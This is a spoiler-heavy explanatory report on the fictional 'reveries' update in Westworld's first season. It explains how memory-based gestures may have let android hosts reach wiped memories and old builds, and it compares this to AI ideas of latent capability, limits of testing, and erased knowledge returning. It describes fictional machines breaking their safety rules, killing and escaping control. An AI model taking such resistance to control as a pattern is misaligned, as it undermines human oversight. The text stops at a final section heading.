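# The Reveries Update in Westworld: A Story of Unanticipated Capability Change

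## What is Westworld, and how were its hosts supposed to work?

The reveries update is a fictional software change in *Westworld*, an HBO science fiction series that began in 2016. The founder of a theme park adds small, lifelike gestures to an update for the park's androids. The gestures draw on memories that the staff believed they had erased, and some of the androids begin to act in ways the staff did not foresee. This report contains spoilers for the whole first season, including its ending.

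### The series and the film

Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy created the series, adapting a 1973 film of the same name that Michael Crichton wrote and directed. The update takes place in the first season, which ran for ten episodes between October and December 2016. Three more seasons followed.

In Crichton's film, tourists at a Wild West park use robots for sport until a robot gunslinger malfunctions and attacks them. According to the *Westworld* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the people who built the park never appear on screen, and the horror ends as soon as the gunslinger is destroyed. Nolan and Joy changed both things in their series. Their park has a designer, Robert Ford, whom the staff can ask about what he did. The androids are now the main characters, an idea Nolan credited to the producer J.J. Abrams in an interview with Ann Farmer, in *Art of Darkness* (2017). Viewers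 therefore see both the engineers trying to diagnose a fault and the machines living through it.

### The park and its one firm rule

Westworld is a park that a corporation named Delos runs in the 2050s. Paying visitors, called guests, stay there among androids, called hosts. The hosts play stock characters from Westerns, such as gunslingers, sheriffs, ranchers, bandits and prostitutes, and they bleed and plead like people. According to the episode recap in Fandom's *The Original*, a fan-written encyclopedia page, the park has 1,400 guests during the first episode, and 200 hosts, a tenth of all hosts, have received the new update. From these figures, the blogger Wyrd Smythe calculated in *Westworld: S1E1* (2018) that there are about 2,000 hosts.

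Some guests come to fish or ride, but many come to do what they could not do at home. One man on the train into the park says he brought his family on his first visit and went "straight evil" on his second, which he calls the best two weeks of his life. Nolan compared the park to open-world video games such as *Grand Theft Auto* when he and Joy spoke to Sam Briger for NPR's *'Westworld' Creators Explore The 'Dark Thrills' Of The Digital Age*.

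The park could not sell these experiences if the hosts could fight back, so it protects guests in more than one way. According to The Independent's *Westworld: Can guests kill other guests?*, a shot from the park's guns tears a guest's clothing and leaves a bruise like a paintball's, but does not wound the guest. The hosts' programming also bars them from harming any living thing, including guests and even flies. Joy told the press about a further safeguard, a "Good Samaritan Reflex" within the hosts. Her example was a bar fight in which one guest pulls a knife on another, mistaking him for a host.

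The rule limits whom a host may harm but still allows violence. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that hosts can and do kill each other because the storylines call for it. A bandit host therefore already has everything he needs to kill a person, but the rule forbids it.

### The people who run it

Robert Ford co-founded the park and still directs it. His partner, Arnold Weber, died there more than thirty years before the main events. Bernard Lowe heads Behavior, the department that programs the hosts. He is himself a host, whom Ford modeled on Arnold, but he does not learn this until late in the season. Elsie Hughes, a programmer under Bernard, investigates odd behavior. Theresa Cullen runs Quality Assurance, or QA, which is responsible for safety and security, and Ashley Stubbs is the security chief. Lee Sizemore writes the storylines.

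These people want different things from the hosts, so they judge proposed changes differently. Theresa has to keep 1,400 guests safe. Sizemore loses storylines whenever hosts are taken out of service, and he thinks the hosts are already too lifelike. Ford disagrees, and in the second episode he tells the whole staff that guests return for the subtleties and the details, not the garish things. A new set of tiny gestures is the kind of improvement one would expect from him, and it seems harmless.

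### Loops and builds

A loop is the scripted routine that a host repeats, with small variations, until the staff reset it. Gizmodo uses the example of Dolores Abernathy, the oldest host still working in the park, who plays a rancher's daughter. She wakes at home, greets her father on the porch, goes into town, drops a can, and finds that her sweetheart Teddy Flood, another host, has come back. A guest can interrupt at any point and draw her into a storyline, after which she returns to her loop.

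The can works as a cue. On one day in the first episode, Teddy picks it up and rides home with Dolores. On another, a guest stops Teddy in the street, and another guest, the Man in Black, who has been coming to the park for over thirty years, hands her the can and says he has other plans for the evening. With neither man to escort her, she goes to paint by the river. The system is working as intended on both days, since Dolores's day has branches and the staff know roughly where each one leads.

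In *These Violent Delights* (2016), the game designer Emily Short writes that hosts can improvise slightly in response to people before they return to their core loops. If a guest starts talking about the outside world, the hosts within earshot stiffen and run through their parts by rote, because the park's fiction depends on their never understanding that their world is fictional.

A host's character is separate from its body. The staff call the configuration that gives a host its current character a build, and one host may have had several. Peter Abernathy plays Dolores's father when the season opens. Before that he was a sheriff, and before that a cult leader who liked to quote Shakespeare in a horror storyline called The Dinner Party. After the staff retire him, they give the father's part to a host who used to tend bar, and the next morning Dolores greets the new man on the porch as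 she greeted the old one.

Each build includes an invented past that fits it. Maeve Millay, the madam of the saloon in the town of Sweetwater, wrongly believes she has held the job for many years. In an earlier build, she lived on the frontier with a daughter. The staff need hosts like Maeve to believe firmly in a false history and have no access to the true one, but a build by itself supplies only the false history.

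### Spoken commands

Staff operate the hosts largely by voice. "Freeze all motor functions" pauses a host, and "bring yourself back online" wakes one from sleep, according to Fandom's *Voice Command*. Ford and others send hosts to sleep by wishing them "a deep and dreamless slumber." Other commands adjust a single faculty. Dolores drops her country manner instantly when told to lose the accent, as Inverse notes. When Stubbs wants to question her after a violent night, he asks for cognition with no emotion, and she stops weeping.

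Staff routinely test a host by asking whether it has ever questioned the nature of its reality, whether it has ever lied to them, and whether it would hurt a living thing. A healthy host answers no. Smythe compared two of these interviews, one of which seems to take place in Arnold's lifetime, and concluded that the script had hardly changed in over thirty years. The test is quick and easy, but it relies on the host to report its own condition.

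Another command, "erase this interaction," removes a conversation from the host's event log. Arnold used it to hide his private talks with Dolores. The park's records of what its hosts have heard therefore omit any conversation that someone chose to erase.

### The wipe

A wipe makes a host's past experiences inaccessible. Staff probably wipe a host when it dies, needs repair or reaches the end of its loop, which for Dolores usually means every night. Briger, in his NPR interview, placed the wipes after traumatic experiences and at the end of a host's storyline, and Farmer describes technicians who repair a host and erase the incident each time a guest maims one. Viewers tend to think of the wipe as nightly, and in Sweetwater the day does seem to start over every morning. But a reset every midnight would disrupt an adventure that takes guests away from town for several days. The schedule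 is also harder to make out farther from town, and We Got This Covered complained that the outer regions have no clear shut-off point at all.

In Fandom's recap, Bernard explains to Elsie that the staff have purged the hosts' earlier experiences but that nothing has overwritten them yet. (The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls these memories "previously overwritten," which does not fit Bernard's explanation.) Ordinary computers handle deleted files in a similar way. Deleting a file from a traditional hard disk removes its entry from the disk's index and marks the space as free, but the contents stay there until the computer reuses the space. Until then, a recovery program can often read them. The hosts keep similar remnants of their earlier experiences, and Ford's gestures draw on them.

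The park could not run as a business without wiping the hosts' memories. One guest can court Dolores on Monday and another can murder her on Tuesday, and she greets each of them as a friendly stranger. The Man in Black taunts her for still not knowing him after thirty years of visits. Wiping a host's memory also lets Delos reuse an expensive machine in a new role without the old role affecting its behavior.

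Wiping the hosts' memories is also a safety measure, although the park's rules do not list it as one. The ban on harming guests is easier to enforce when no host has a reason to break it. In the second episode, a programmer remarks that dreams are mostly memories, and that the staff would be in deep trouble if the hosts ever remembered what the guests did to them. Jezebel's *In Westworld, We Watch Hosts Discover Their Own Trauma* quotes the line, and Culturess' *Westworld Recap* (2016) identifies the programmer as Elsie.

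Elsie also explains that the programmers gave the hosts the concept of dreams, and of nightmares in particular, in case they remember a repair session. A host that recalls men in protective suits bending over it will assume it had a nightmare. Maeve advises a colleague who has nightmares to close her eyes and count backward from three. So the people who designed the memory wipe expected it to fail occasionally, and they taught the hosts to disbelieve any memories that remained. That may be adequate for a stray image, but it is a weak defense against memories that keep coming and fit together.

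### Some terms from software and AI

The staff's arguments about the update turn on a few ideas that come from ordinary software work.

A **staged release** gives an update to part of a population first, so that faults can be found before everyone has it. A phone maker might send an update to 1% of its phones, watch the crash reports for a week, and then send it to the rest. Westworld has something like this, at least in effect, since 90% of the hosts don't have the update when the trouble starts.

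A **rollback** returns a system to the version it had before an update. If a new version of a banking app locks customers out, the bank can restore the old version, but that won't undo problems the update already caused, such as a failed rent payment. Theresa wants a rollback as soon as the first host breaks down, and Sizemore protests that losing 200 hosts will wreck his storylines.

A system's **capability** is what it is able to do, and its **propensity** is what it tends to do. An email program is able to delete every message in an account, but people don't worry about this because it does so only when the owner asks. Someone who watched the program for a month and saw no mass deletion would learn about its propensity but almost nothing about its capability. Researchers make the same distinction for AI systems. A chatbot may be able to write an insulting letter yet decline nearly every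 time. Westworld's bandit hosts are fully capable of killing but supposedly have no propensity to kill guests.

A **latent capability** is an ability that a system already has but does not show until something gives access to it. For years, many smartphones contained a chip that could receive FM radio, but the makers left the function switched off. On some models, a software change alone could enable it. An engineer could have learned of this ability from the chip's specification, even though it did not appear in the phone's menus.

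The owner and the engineer differ over what counts as a surprise, so **unanticipated change** here means a change that a named person or group did not foresee at release, even if others did. Theresa, Bernard and Elsie did not foresee what the hosts would do after the update. Ford may have, but the staff are slow to ask him.

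## What did the reveries update change in the hosts?

The update gave hosts gestures based on their own pasts. Their existing small mannerisms were generic movements that the staff could give to any host. Each of Ford's reveries refers to something that happened to one particular host, and the staff believed that hosts could no longer access such memories.

### The gesture in Clementine

Viewers first see a reverie in Clementine Pennyfeather, who works in Maeve's saloon. Early in the first episode, she sits in the laboratory and brushes a finger across her lips while Bernard and Elsie watch. In the episode recap on Fandom's Westworld Wiki, Bernard asks Elsie whether she notices anything different about the gesture, and she answers, "Her finger. That's not standard."

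Bernard explains that Ford's update added a new class of gestures called reveries, a word for daydreams, and that each is linked to a specific memory. This should not work once staff have wiped a host's memories. TV Fanatic's *Westworld Season 1 Episode 1 Review* (2016) notes the problem, referring to "memories that shouldn't exist." Bernard says Ford found a way for the gestures to reach experiences that remain after the wipe, "like a subconscious."

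Elsie treats the change as a selling point. She calls Clementine "a hooker with hidden depths," according to Westworld Wiki's *Clementine Pennyfeather*. Bernard also thinks tiny things like this make guests fall in love with the hosts.

Later in the episode, Bernard admires the way Theresa's brow arcs when she is angry, and asks if he can record it for his team. Behavior probably collects ordinary gestures this way, copying a movement from a person so that any host can use it. A reverie depends on the history of the host that performs it, so it can't be copied from Theresa. Reveries should therefore differ from host to host, which may be part of their appeal to Ford, who remarks to Bernard that the early hosts had a problem with repetition.

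No character identifies the memory behind Clementine's gesture. A clearer example of a possible reverie comes at the end of the episode, when Teddy wakes on the train and absently rubs the place where a bandit shot him the day before. In the notes on the first episode, Smythe points out that Teddy seemed fine the morning after the Man in Black shot him. But the writers do not reveal whether Teddy has the update.

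### From a stored memory to changed behavior

The mechanism has five steps, and the dialogue supports some of them better than others.

1. The host stores its experiences. Bernard states this in the scene with Clementine. In the eighth episode, according to Smythe's notes on *Westworld*, a repair technician named Felix tells Maeve that hosts have perfect memory, unlike people.
2. The wipe blocks access to those experiences. Staff state this too, but the writers never explain how the block works, so the comparison with deleted computer files is an inference.
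3. The update opens a new route to the experiences. Bernard states that Ford found one. He does not explain how it selects a memory, or whether anything confines it to gestures.
4. The memory produces a gesture. Bernard states this as well, and Clementine's finger is his example. Fans writing on the Westworld Wiki could not tell whether her memory was a pleasant one.
5. The memory affects the host's speech, feelings and aims. Here Bernard offers only a diagnosis, which he makes after watching one host break down.

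Later dialogue gives some support to the fifth step. In the seventh episode, Bernard tells Theresa that hosts become able to depart from their programming by remembering past iterations, and that memory and improvisation are connected. The Julian Jaynes Society's *Westworld & The Bicameral Mind* (2016) quotes the lines. The society promotes the psychologist's theory of consciousness, on which the series draws. But in the quoted lines, Bernard is talking about hosts in general and does not mention the update.

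The word "subconscious" suggests that the gestures were supposed to draw on memories without the host recalling them. A person may tense up at the smell of petrol without thinking of the car crash that made it unpleasant. In the same way, Clementine could touch her lips without knowing why. She couldn't tell a guest about the memory or brood over it, because only a trace of it would show in her behavior. A host that recalls the memory itself can talk about it and act on it.

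*HBO's Westworld will make you question your own humanity*, an article in The Week, conflates these two possibilities. It describes hosts who can introspect while they talk to guests, which is far more than Clementine does on her stool. But it also says that the reveries seem to work too well and that hosts start to break down under the horror of what they remember, which fairly describes Peter Abernathy.

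### Peter Abernathy's interview

Abernathy, the host who plays Dolores's father, finds a photograph in the dirt of his ranch. It shows a woman in a modern city. Dolores glances at it and says "Doesn't look like anything to me," as a host should when it sees something from outside the park's fiction. Her father sits up all night staring at it. In the morning he misses his cue in their porch conversation, tells her to leave, and quotes *The Tempest*, saying that hell is empty and the devils are here. The staff bring him in, and Ford questions him while Bernard and Theresa watch.

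Ford first asks Abernathy to access his "previous configuration," and Abernathy becomes the friendly rancher again. He gives his name and lists his main drives, which are to tend his herd, look after his wife and protect Dolores. Then he grows frightened. He says he has to warn Dolores and that she has to get out because of the things "they" do to her. A moment later, still speaking to Ford, he changes "they" to "you."

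Ford stops Abernathy and asks for his current build. When Ford asks his name again, Abernathy quotes Gertrude Stein's line about a rose, then says he intends to meet his maker. Ford tells him he is in luck. Abernathy threatens revenge in words from *Henry IV* and *King Lear*, then seizes Ford's arms.

Ford gets the rancher by asking for Abernathy's previous configuration and gets the threats by asking for his current build, the reverse of what one would expect. Perhaps the breakdown had already altered the current build, so Ford had to use the previous one to find the character the staff intended.

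Bernard says that nobody programmed these behaviors. Ford recognizes the Shakespeare and reminds him that the park has used Abernathy in several roles. Abernathy has been the rancher for ten years. Before that he was the sheriff, and earlier still a cult leader called the Professor, who liked to quote Shakespeare, John Donne and Gertrude Stein. Bernard concludes that the reveries are letting Abernathy access "fragments of prior builds." Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 2* credits this theory to Ford, but in the fuller recap it is Bernard's, and Ford only plays it down, calling it "our old work coming back to haunt us."

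The staff wrote a drive to protect Dolores into Abernathy's role as the rancher. Once he also remembers what guests do to her, he would naturally tell her to run, so his warning can be explained without an old build. Both the drive and the memories were in him before the update, but nothing had connected them.

The quotations are harder to explain. Abernathy may simply remember lines he used to speak, such as those from Shakespeare, or he may have regained some of the settings that made him the Professor. Only the second would be a safety concern, because the Professor was a cult leader. Abernathy's menacing manner suggests more than recall. In *The maze wasn't made for you*, the television scholar Florent Favard also reads the update as giving hosts access to their previous builds or roles as well as their memories. If so, the update did more than Bernard described to Elsie, since his explanation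 involved only past experiences.

Nothing Abernathy says in the interview clearly comes from the sheriff. But the staff might not notice if it did, because the rancher's life story includes years as a lawman. Dolores teases him on the porch for telling stories about those years to every boy who came courting. An old memory that fits the host's present character looks like normal behavior, while the Professor's lines stand out because ranchers don't usually quote Gertrude Stein.

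### Why a small edit can have large effects

Ford's edit makes a host's behavior depend on its memories, which did not affect it before. This change is much larger than it looks from the edit's intended result, a few extra movements of the hands and face. In simplified form, a host's response before the update is r = f(s), where s is a stimulus, such as an insult, and f is the host's build. After the update, the response is r = f(s, m), where m is whichever of the host's memories the stimulus brings up.

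In his interview, Abernathy answers the same question differently depending on which part of his past he is drawing on. Ford asks for his name twice in a few minutes, and Abernathy answers once as a rancher and once with a line from Gertrude Stein.

The update makes hosts much harder to test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that testers want to check how a host responds to 50 stimuli, such as a drawn gun, a marriage proposal or a fly on the cheek. Without the update, they have 50 cases to run, which takes less than an hour at a minute per case. If any of 1,000 stored memories can affect each response, they have 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 cases, which takes almost 35 days without a break. If two memories can act together, 1,000 memories make 499,500 pairs, and the testers have nearly 25 million cases. The number keeps growing because the host adds new memories every day it works.

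Testing a sample of the cases could easily miss the dangerous ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of the 50,000 cases lead to dangerous behavior and the testers run 500 cases at random. They would have only about a 10% chance of finding even one dangerous case.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Most memories wouldn't affect most responses, and sensible testers would start with a host's murders before testing its uneventful memories. But they would first need to know each host's history. The park keeps records of its hosts' roles, yet Bernard, who runs the department, has to look up what Abernathy was before he was a sheriff, and Ford remembers the answer before Bernard finds it.

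After the update, tests on one host also reveal little about another. When 200 hosts share the same gesture code and cannot use their pasts, a fault in one will probably appear in others, so the staff can learn a lot by testing a few. Once the hosts can use their pasts, the staff must test 50,000 cases for each host, or 10 million in all.

The same update affects Clementine and Abernathy differently. Clementine was already working at the same saloon thirty years earlier, and the update gives her a wistful touch of the lips. Abernathy has been a rancher, a sheriff and the leader of a cannibal cult, and by Bernard's account the update gives him the voice of the Professor. Someone who had examined only Clementine would have had good reason to approve the release. Bernard, who had examined her, told Ford that the reveries were beautiful.

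### A new capability or a latent one?

One can describe what happened to Abernathy as a new capability, or as a latent one that the update exposed. To find the trouble, the staff needed to study Ford's code if the capability was new and the hosts if it was latent.

There is good evidence that it was latent. Abernathy had carried the Professor around for more than ten years. People at the park had written the Professor's taste for quotations and the rancher's wish to protect his daughter. The staff even had a word for what went wrong. Theresa says that if Abernathy has "breached," policy requires them to put him down, and Elsie explains in a later episode that a breach means a host recalling its previous builds, according to Westworld Wiki's *Peter Abernathy*. People rarely write a policy for something they think impossible. Either hosts had recalled old builds before, or the staff feared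 that they could. The programmers' precaution of teaching hosts about nightmares points the same way. (AI researchers face a similar worry when they try to erase information from a model and it later returns.)

The argument that the update gave hosts a new capability is that, in normal operation, they could not use their memories before it, even though those memories were still stored. Ford also had to do more than give them access, since he had to build something that turned a memory into a movement.

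Access to the past may also give a host abilities that no earlier build had. A host that remembers earlier days can notice patterns across them and hold a grudge, which a host that knows only today cannot do. Walter, a bandit who goes on a killing spree in the first episode, may be an example, since all six hosts he kills had killed him in earlier storylines, according to Uproxx's *'Westworld' Asks How Much The Robots Really Remember In "The Stray"*. If Bernard is right that improvisation grows out of memory, the update supplied an ingredient of many behaviors that nobody had written.

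Each description fits part of the change. The memories, the quotations and the protective drive were latent, and the update added a regular way for them to affect a host's present behavior. In Abernathy's case the latent part matters more. An engineer with a list of his earlier roles could not have predicted when he would break down, but could have guessed that a cult leader might emerge if he did. Watching him would not have been enough, since the staff apparently saw no sign of the Professor in the ten years he spent tending his herd and worrying about his daughter's suitors.

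## Which of the hosts' new behaviors came from the update?

The update probably contributed to most of the strange behavior in the first three episodes, but it fully explains very little of that behavior. The staff suspect the update early because Ford's code is the newest in the hosts and the trouble starts soon after it arrives. But the hosts also run on decades of older code, guests leave things lying around, technicians adjust settings, and somebody is using hosts to smuggle data out of the park.

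To tell these causes apart, it helps to know whether the host had the update and whether its behavior draws on a memory it should have lost. The writers often don't make clear whether a host had the update. Clementine has it, and the staff treat the sheriff, Walter and Abernathy as if they do too. Dolores may have it. Theresa recalls the updated hosts under cover of a staged saloon robbery, and Elsie, after putting Dolores to sleep, reports, "We got them all." But Dolores was sobbing in the street over Teddy's body, so the staff would probably have collected her even if she didn't have the update.

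| Behavior | Episode | Possible effect of the update | Other causes | Link to the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheriff's seizure | 1 | A memory that he could not handle | Ordinary breakdown | Likely, unproven |
| Walter's killings | 1 | Memories of his own deaths | Arnold's voice | Strong |
| Abernathy's fixation | 1 | Memories of earlier builds | A photograph from outside | Strong |
| Dolores kills a fly | 1 | Perhaps the slap itself | Arnold's changes to her; Abernathy's whisper | Weak |
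| Maeve's flashbacks | 2 | Easier access to an earlier build | Old trauma; the phrase; new settings | Moderate |
| Dolores's escape | 3 | Memories of earlier attacks | A voice; a hidden gun | Strong for the memories, weak for the shooting |
| The stray | 3 | None evident | Data smuggling | None |

### The sheriff and Walter

Sheriff Pickett is the first host to malfunction. He is leading two guests on a hunt for a bandit when they find a body on the trail. A fly lands on his cheek, and he begins to repeat himself as if he were having a stroke. The guests leave him standing there.

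When Theresa asks whether the update is to blame, Bernard neither confirms it nor rules it out, according to Fandom's recap. The timing is suspicious, since Bernard says the park has gone more than thirty years without a critical failure. But the sheriff doesn't quote old lines or recognize anyone. The body may have reminded him of an earlier death, which is the sort of accident the update makes possible, but he could also have broken down for an unrelated reason.

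Walter is a bandit who raids the Abernathy ranch with his partner Rebus. He shoots several hosts, pours milk over the bodies, and says he is not going to die this time. Elsie later discovers that all six of his victims had killed him before. This is good evidence that he remembered them, though less decisive than it sounds. Walter works with a small cast of hosts, and one storyline calls for him and Rebus to turn on each other, so many of the hosts near him had probably killed him at some point. If half of them had, six victims chosen at random would all have killed him before about once in 64 tries. His remark about not dying this time is harder to explain without memory.

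Walter leaves the two guests in the saloon unharmed and tells them only that the milk is not for them. The update seems to have changed how readily he kills other hosts but left the ban on harming guests in place.

### Arnold's voice

Walter talks to someone called Arnold while he kills. Arnold was Ford's partner and had been dead for more than thirty years, and a set of memory-based gestures would not give a host a reason to address him. In AceShowbiz's *Westworld Episode 1.03 The Stray*, Bernard tells Ford that the malfunctioning hosts are all talking to Arnold.

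Ford explains that Arnold wanted to make the hosts conscious. In dialogue quoted on IMDb, he describes Arnold's plan as a pyramid with memory at the bottom, then improvisation, then self-interest. Arnold never reached the top, but he based his idea of it on the bicameral mind, a theory that early humans mistook their own thoughts for the voices of gods. According to Vice's *The Third Episode of Westworld Was Skull Crushing and Intense*, Arnold hoped to "bootstrap" consciousness by having hosts hear their code as the voice of God.

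Arnold's method disturbed hosts long before Ford's update. Doux Reviews (2016) describes a flashback in which early hosts talk to themselves in a church because Arnold's instructions are making them slightly crazy. His work also survives in later hosts such as Bernard, who learns in the ninth episode that Arnold, rather than Ford, built the most elegant parts of his mind (TVmaze, *The Well-Tempered Clavier Recap*).

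Walter's rampage therefore probably required both founders' work. Ford's update restored Walter's memories, which form the bottom layer of Arnold's pyramid, and Arnold's old instructions gave him someone to talk to about them.

### The photograph

At the start of the second episode, Elsie is still studying why Abernathy broke down. According to *HBO's Westworld Recap*, she points out that other faulty hosts reacted at once, while he went home and seemed to think about the photograph. Westworld Wiki's *Chestnut* reports that she blames Ford's addition to the update, because Abernathy should not have been able to brood on a picture all night.

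Dolores looked at the same photograph on the same evening and saw nothing in it, so the picture alone does not break a host. Bernard and Ford also discuss whether a photograph could do so much damage, although the recaps disagree about which of them doubts it. They consider sabotage, but Ford prefers the more ordinary explanation that anyone who builds such complicated machines should expect some strange failures.

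The update does not explain why Abernathy could see the photograph, since the software filter that hid it from Dolores should have hidden it from him too. Bernard described a link between memories and gestures, which should not change what a host can see. Perhaps a memory of a lab, or of guests talking about home, gave the photograph a meaning that the filter could not hide. In that case, the update made Abernathy vulnerable and the photograph triggered his new behavior. He would probably have left the photograph in the dirt without the update, and he might have gone on herding cattle for some time if he had never found it.

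### Why the fly matters

Early in the first episode, a fly crawls across Dolores's open eye in the laboratory and she doesn't react. Another crosses Teddy's eye while he sits on a porch, and he ignores it. Bernard reassures Theresa that even the broken sheriff "literally couldn't hurt a fly." Near the end, Stubbs asks Dolores whether she would ever hurt a living thing, and she says of course not. In the episode's last moments, back on her porch, she slaps and kills a fly on her neck.

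Joy explained the choice of insect in TVLine's *Westworld EPs Dish Dolores' Decision, Ford's Plan, Other Parks And Season 2*, calling flies "the one not-programmed creature in the park" and Dolores's slap a harbinger. The staff build the horses in a laboratory, and Ford can stop a rattlesnake with a gesture. A host that kills a fly therefore harms a living thing, while shooting a horse only damages Delos's property. Apart from attacking a person, Dolores could hardly have given clearer evidence that the ban no longer restrained her.

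Something about Dolores was different, even if she slapped at an itch without recognizing an insect. Teddy was awake and in the park when the fly walked over his eyeball, and he had no such reflex. But a reflex of that kind would not show that Dolores could shoot a guest.

It is hard to blame the update for the difference. A slap at the neck is the kind of small, lifelike movement that Ford wanted, so it could be a reverie. Yet Dolores had broken the ban decades earlier. In its recap of the finale, Fetchland explains that Arnold merged her with a violent character named Wyatt and had her massacre the other hosts and then shoot Arnold himself. Whatever let her do that existed long before Ford wrote the reveries. Her father had also just whispered something in her ear, which may also have contributed.

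### Can one host infect another?

Elsie worries that Abernathy's fault is contagious. In TVmaze's *Chestnut Recap*, she asks to bring in every host that had contact with him, including Dolores. Bernard replies that the staff have already examined and cleared Dolores, and tells Elsie not to dream up wild stories. In the official description on Apple TV's *Chestnut* page, the debate is between Bernard and Theresa instead. In the recaps, Theresa mostly wants to know whether the problem is over, and Bernard says the hosts are back to normal.

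Bernard's argument is reasonable if the fault is in the code. A bad line of code in Abernathy wouldn't reach another host unless something copied it there, and nobody suggests that hosts exchange code by talking. But Abernathy did pass something to Dolores when he whispered a line from *Romeo and Juliet*, "These violent delights have violent ends." Dolores repeats it to Stubbs and says she doesn't know what it means. As she speaks, a flash of memory shows her father still whispering, so he may have told her more than she reports.

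In the second episode, Dolores stops in the street in Sweetwater. She hears a man's voice say "Remember" and sees the place strewn with bodies and a wolf loping among them. Maeve tells her to move along, and Dolores answers with her father's line. Soon afterward, while Maeve is giving a guest her usual patter, she remembers a man attacking her and a small girl.

Words can change a host's state because the staff designed hosts to obey spoken commands. Elsie can put Dolores to sleep with a sentence, so the Shakespeare line could be another command that someone planted. Arnold speaks the line in the finale's flashback, just before Dolores shoots him, which suggests it mattered long before the update.

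The phrase could also spread the fault without being a command. In the formula r = f(s, m), it would be a stimulus, s, that brings up violent memories, m. Each host has its own memories, so the same words could make Dolores see a massacre and Maeve see a child. Each host could also remember the phrase and repeat it to others. Hearing it would not change Dolores's code, so a programmer who compared her code before and after would find no difference. Rolling back the update in Abernathy would not undo the effect of what he had already said.

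This theory rests on a chain of three hosts, and both links could have other causes. Dolores had just watched her father collapse and Teddy die. Maeve's troubles began before the update. Clementine, the only host in the saloon who certainly has the update, has nightmares in the second episode although no one says the phrase to her on screen. The phrase may have helped spread the fault, but hosts could evidently be disturbed without it.

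### Maeve's flashbacks

Maeve began resisting control about a year before the series begins, when Ford had not yet released the reveries, so they can't have caused it. Collider's recap of the eighth episode says the Man in Black killed Maeve's daughter while Maeve was playing a homesteader. The staff brought Maeve in hysterical, and she ignored their voice commands. When Ford tried to take the memory away, she told him the pain was all she had left of her daughter, then stabbed herself in the throat. Gizmodo also attributes her resistance to the trauma of the murder.

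She may also have been remembering things for longer than she knew. In the fourth episode, she draws a figure in a protective suit and goes to hide the picture under the floorboards of her room, where she finds a pile of similar drawings. ScreenCrush's *‘Westworld’ Season 1, Episode 4 Recap* takes the pile to mean that she has made the same discovery repeatedly. The number of drawings suggests that some are older than the update, though the update might have revived the memory after each wipe.

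The technicians then doubled Maeve's aggression because her flashbacks were putting guests off. She put off more guests by shoving one against a post, and the technicians planned to decommission her in the morning. Elsie disapproved of the increased aggression, saved a copy of Maeve's configuration and made small adjustments, including raising her emotional acuity, according to TVmaze. Maeve became good at her job again. But the higher emotional acuity may have made her memories more upsetting. After a guest shot Teddy in front of her, she relived the attack on her home at much greater length.

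In that nightmare the Man in Black comes at her with a knife. She counts backward to wake herself and opens her eyes during surgery. Felix and Sylvester, the two technicians working on her abdomen, blame each other for not putting her to sleep properly. She threatens them with a scalpel, runs, and sees Teddy's body among the damaged hosts before they catch her.

A careless technician may therefore have contributed as much as Ford's code to Maeve's first look behind the scenes. In the sixth episode, she gets Felix and Sylvester to raise her intelligence to the maximum. In the finale, she learns that someone using the name Arnold had altered her code and scripted her escape. The update may have helped her remember her daughter, but other people's changes strongly influenced what she did next.

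### Dolores in the barn

By the third episode, Dolores has dug up a revolver and put it in a drawer. She looks in the mirror, a voice asks whether she remembers, and she sees the Man in Black standing over her in the barn. When she looks in the drawer again, the gun is gone. Smythe's notes on *Westworld* suggest that she hid it in the hay and forgot.

Later Teddy tries to teach her to shoot, but she cannot pull the trigger. The park lets only some hosts use weapons, and a rancher's daughter apparently isn't one of them. That night, bandits attack the ranch as they have many times before, and Rebus drags her into the barn. She remembers the Man in Black in the same position and hears a voice say, "Kill him," and this time she fires. Outside, she sees herself shot in the stomach, finds she is unhurt, and rides away before it can happen.

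ScreenCrush reads the vision as an expanded reverie, in which Dolores recalls an earlier shooting and so avoids a new one. This is the most useful thing any host does with a memory in the first three episodes. The attack seemed new to her on other nights, but now she has some idea of what comes next. If she has the update, it is a good explanation for how she recognizes the danger.

Being able to remember an attack would not give Dolores permission to fire a gun. She acts on an order from a voice that Smythe's *Westworld* notes describe as female and probably her own, which fits Arnold's scheme better than the gestures Ford added. Rebus is a host, so shooting him does not break the ban on harming people.

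The episode ends with Dolores collapsing at the camp of a guest named William. William is the Man in Black as a young man, and this scene takes place decades before her flight from the ranch. Smythe noticed that she leaves the ranch on horseback but reaches the camp on foot, while AceShowbiz wrongly describes her as riding straight there. The update can explain her flight from the ranch, but not anything she does on her first journey with William, including the odd visions and voices she experiences along the way.

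### The stray

The update had no evident role in the case that looks most like a robot rebellion, in which a woodcutter leaves his loop and disappears into the hills. The other hosts at his camp sit without a fire because none of them is allowed to touch an axe. Elsie and Stubbs find carvings that Stubbs takes for the constellation Orion, but Bernard later notices that the belt has four stars instead of three.

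Elsie and Stubbs find the woodcutter asleep in a ravine. When Stubbs starts to saw off his head to take back for study, the woodcutter wakes, fights him off and climbs out. He lifts a boulder over Elsie, then smashes his own head with it. Someone had altered him to send data out of the park by satellite, so his behavior wasn't a failure of the update. Smythe supposes that he destroyed himself to hide the evidence.

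### Why a rollback could not restore Maeve

In the finale, Maeve asks Bernard to remove the memories of her daughter. According to Fetchland, he says he can't, because they have become a critical part of her structure and taking them out would destroy her. He adds that she couldn't learn from her mistakes if she couldn't remember them.

Bernard's answer makes more sense given what Maeve has done with those memories since the staff erased, or nearly erased, them a year earlier. She drew what she remembered, found the older drawings, worked out that her life in the saloon was false and began to plan an escape. If a memory shapes a host's response and the host remembers that response, later memories carry the effects of the earlier one. A technician who deleted only Maeve's memories of her daughter would leave a year's worth of fear, suspicion and plans with nothing to explain them.

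A rollback would not solve this problem. It could remove the new route to Maeve's memories and restore the settings that Elsie saved, but to restore Maeve as she was, the staff would also have to undo everything she had learned since. They would then be replacing her with an earlier host who had the same face. Delos might accept that, as it had replaced her personality before, but Maeve was asking to lose the pain and remain herself, which is harder to do.

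Bernard may be wrong about what is possible. Felix has just repaired him after a gunshot to the head, and Bernard has recently learned that Ford invented his grief for a dead son. He has reasons to think that painful memories hold a host together. But he also knows more about the hosts' minds than almost anyone except Ford, and what Maeve does in the finale fits his answer. She tells Felix that the girl was never her daughter, but the memory still affects her choice on the train.

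### How much of the awakening the update explains

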